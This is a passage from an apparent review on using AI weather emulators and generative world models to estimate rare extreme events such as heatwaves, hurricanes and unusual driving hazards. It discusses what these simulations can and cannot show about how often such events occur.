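The three October studies of records all use data from 2022, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. They also define records separately for each location, so none of them tests whether the models can extrapolate beyond all of their training data. The withheld-cyclone experiment is still the most direct evidence on that question, but it used an older deterministic model. We would learn more from repeating it with a modern ensemble than from another comparison on local records.

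### Searching for rare events with an emulator

Planners often need to know how likely and how severe extreme heatwaves are, including those expected once in a thousand years. A physics-based climate model would have to simulate at least 10,000 years to estimate this reliably. An AI emulator can simulate that many years with little computing power, but if its distribution of extreme temperatures is wrong, a longer simulation makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

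Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, use the emulator to guide a physics-based model instead:

1. Start 400 summer simulations in PlaSim, a simplified climate model.
2. At intervals, have the emulator forecast how hot each simulation will be in the target week.
3. Copy the promising simulations and stop some of the others. A simulation that is split into four counts a quarter as much in each copy, so copying doesn't inflate the probability.
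4. Continue in PlaSim, repeat, and finally add up the weights of the simulations that reached the heatwave.

The physics-based model produces every heatwave, so a poor emulator makes the search less efficient but doesn't bias the answer. For heatwaves in France and the US Midwest, the 400 guided simulations matched a reference set of 50,000 simulations up to the reference set's limit, with about a hundredth of the computation for many of the rarest events. The reduction was smaller, a factor of 10 to 25, when measured by the precision of the French probabilities. Without guidance, 400 simulations were accurate only for heatwaves that occur about once in 50 years or more often.

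The researchers also ran the emulator alone 50,000 times. It had learned from 100 years of PlaSim data, and its estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that recur within decades. For France, its estimate was right for heatwaves that recur about every 2,000 years, but only because its curve happened to cross the true one there. Checking only that point would not have revealed the emulator's errors.

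*Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (Schreck, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) uses only the emulator's simulations to estimate how often hurricanes form. It splits a hurricane's growth into stages of falling air pressure and estimates the chance of reaching each stage from the one before. For the weather just before Hurricane Earl in 2022, disturbances reached the first stage 0.0837 times a day, and the chances of reaching each of the next four were 0.258, 0.679, 0.596 and 0.359. Multiplying these gives 0.0031 hurricanes a day, or one in about 320 days if those conditions persisted. Early organisation was the main obstacle, since 0.258 was the smallest of the four chances.

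Across 98 starting states, this method gave on average 1.03 times the rate that Schreck and colleagues got by counting hurricanes in ordinary runs of the same emulator. This confirms the method's arithmetic but, as they point out, doesn't show that the emulator's hurricanes form as often as real ones.

### Checking events that nobody has recorded

A generated event can be possible even if we don't know how often it would occur. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to a weather model's starting conditions for Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the model gave it a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and hit the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. An emergency planner can use such a storm as a scenario after checking that a physics-based model produces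 a similar one from the same starting conditions. An insurer also needs the storm's probability, which a deliberate search doesn't provide.

Withholding real events from training is a good test of whether a generator can produce something new. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, whose developers removed the 96 most extreme rainstorms, including Hurricane Harvey, from its training data. Given the first rainfall of each missing storm and an instruction to generate an extreme one, StormGen produced many storms in the excluded range of length and intensity. This shows that it can go beyond its training data, but not how often such storms occur, because StormGen was instructed to make them extreme.

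The same distinction matters for driving. Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, built the Waymo World Model on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). The Waymo model generates camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements) for situations such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* reports that Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously and billions more in simulation. According to the trade site Martechvibe, Waymo's announcement included no benchmark comparisons or independent validation data.

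Engineers can't learn how often elephants appear on real roads from billions of simulated miles, because they decide when to add one. The overall crash rate is the sum, over all situations, of how often each occurs times the chance that it leads to a crash. Simulation can help estimate only the chance of a crash. Suppose a situation occurs once in 100 million miles and the car crashes in 20% of simulated cases. That adds one crash per 500 million miles, or ten if the situation is really ten times as common. Even 200 million real miles without a case would only rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one in 67 million miles. Better estimates have to come from outside the fleet, for example from police, weather or wildlife records.

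A simulator can estimate the chance of a crash accurately only if the simulated elephant moves and reacts to the car as a real one would, and returns the right lidar signal. Engineers can test parts of this separately. They can drive towards an elephant-sized dummy on a closed track and compare the real and simulated lidar data. They can also withhold recorded near misses from training, give the model the opening seconds and the recorded actions, and compare its prediction with what happened. The driving models described earlier, which turned collisions into safe outcomes, would fail this test.

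Such checks work best for dangers that resemble something on record. They miss situations that nobody has thought to generate, and the calculated crash rate omits those situations too.
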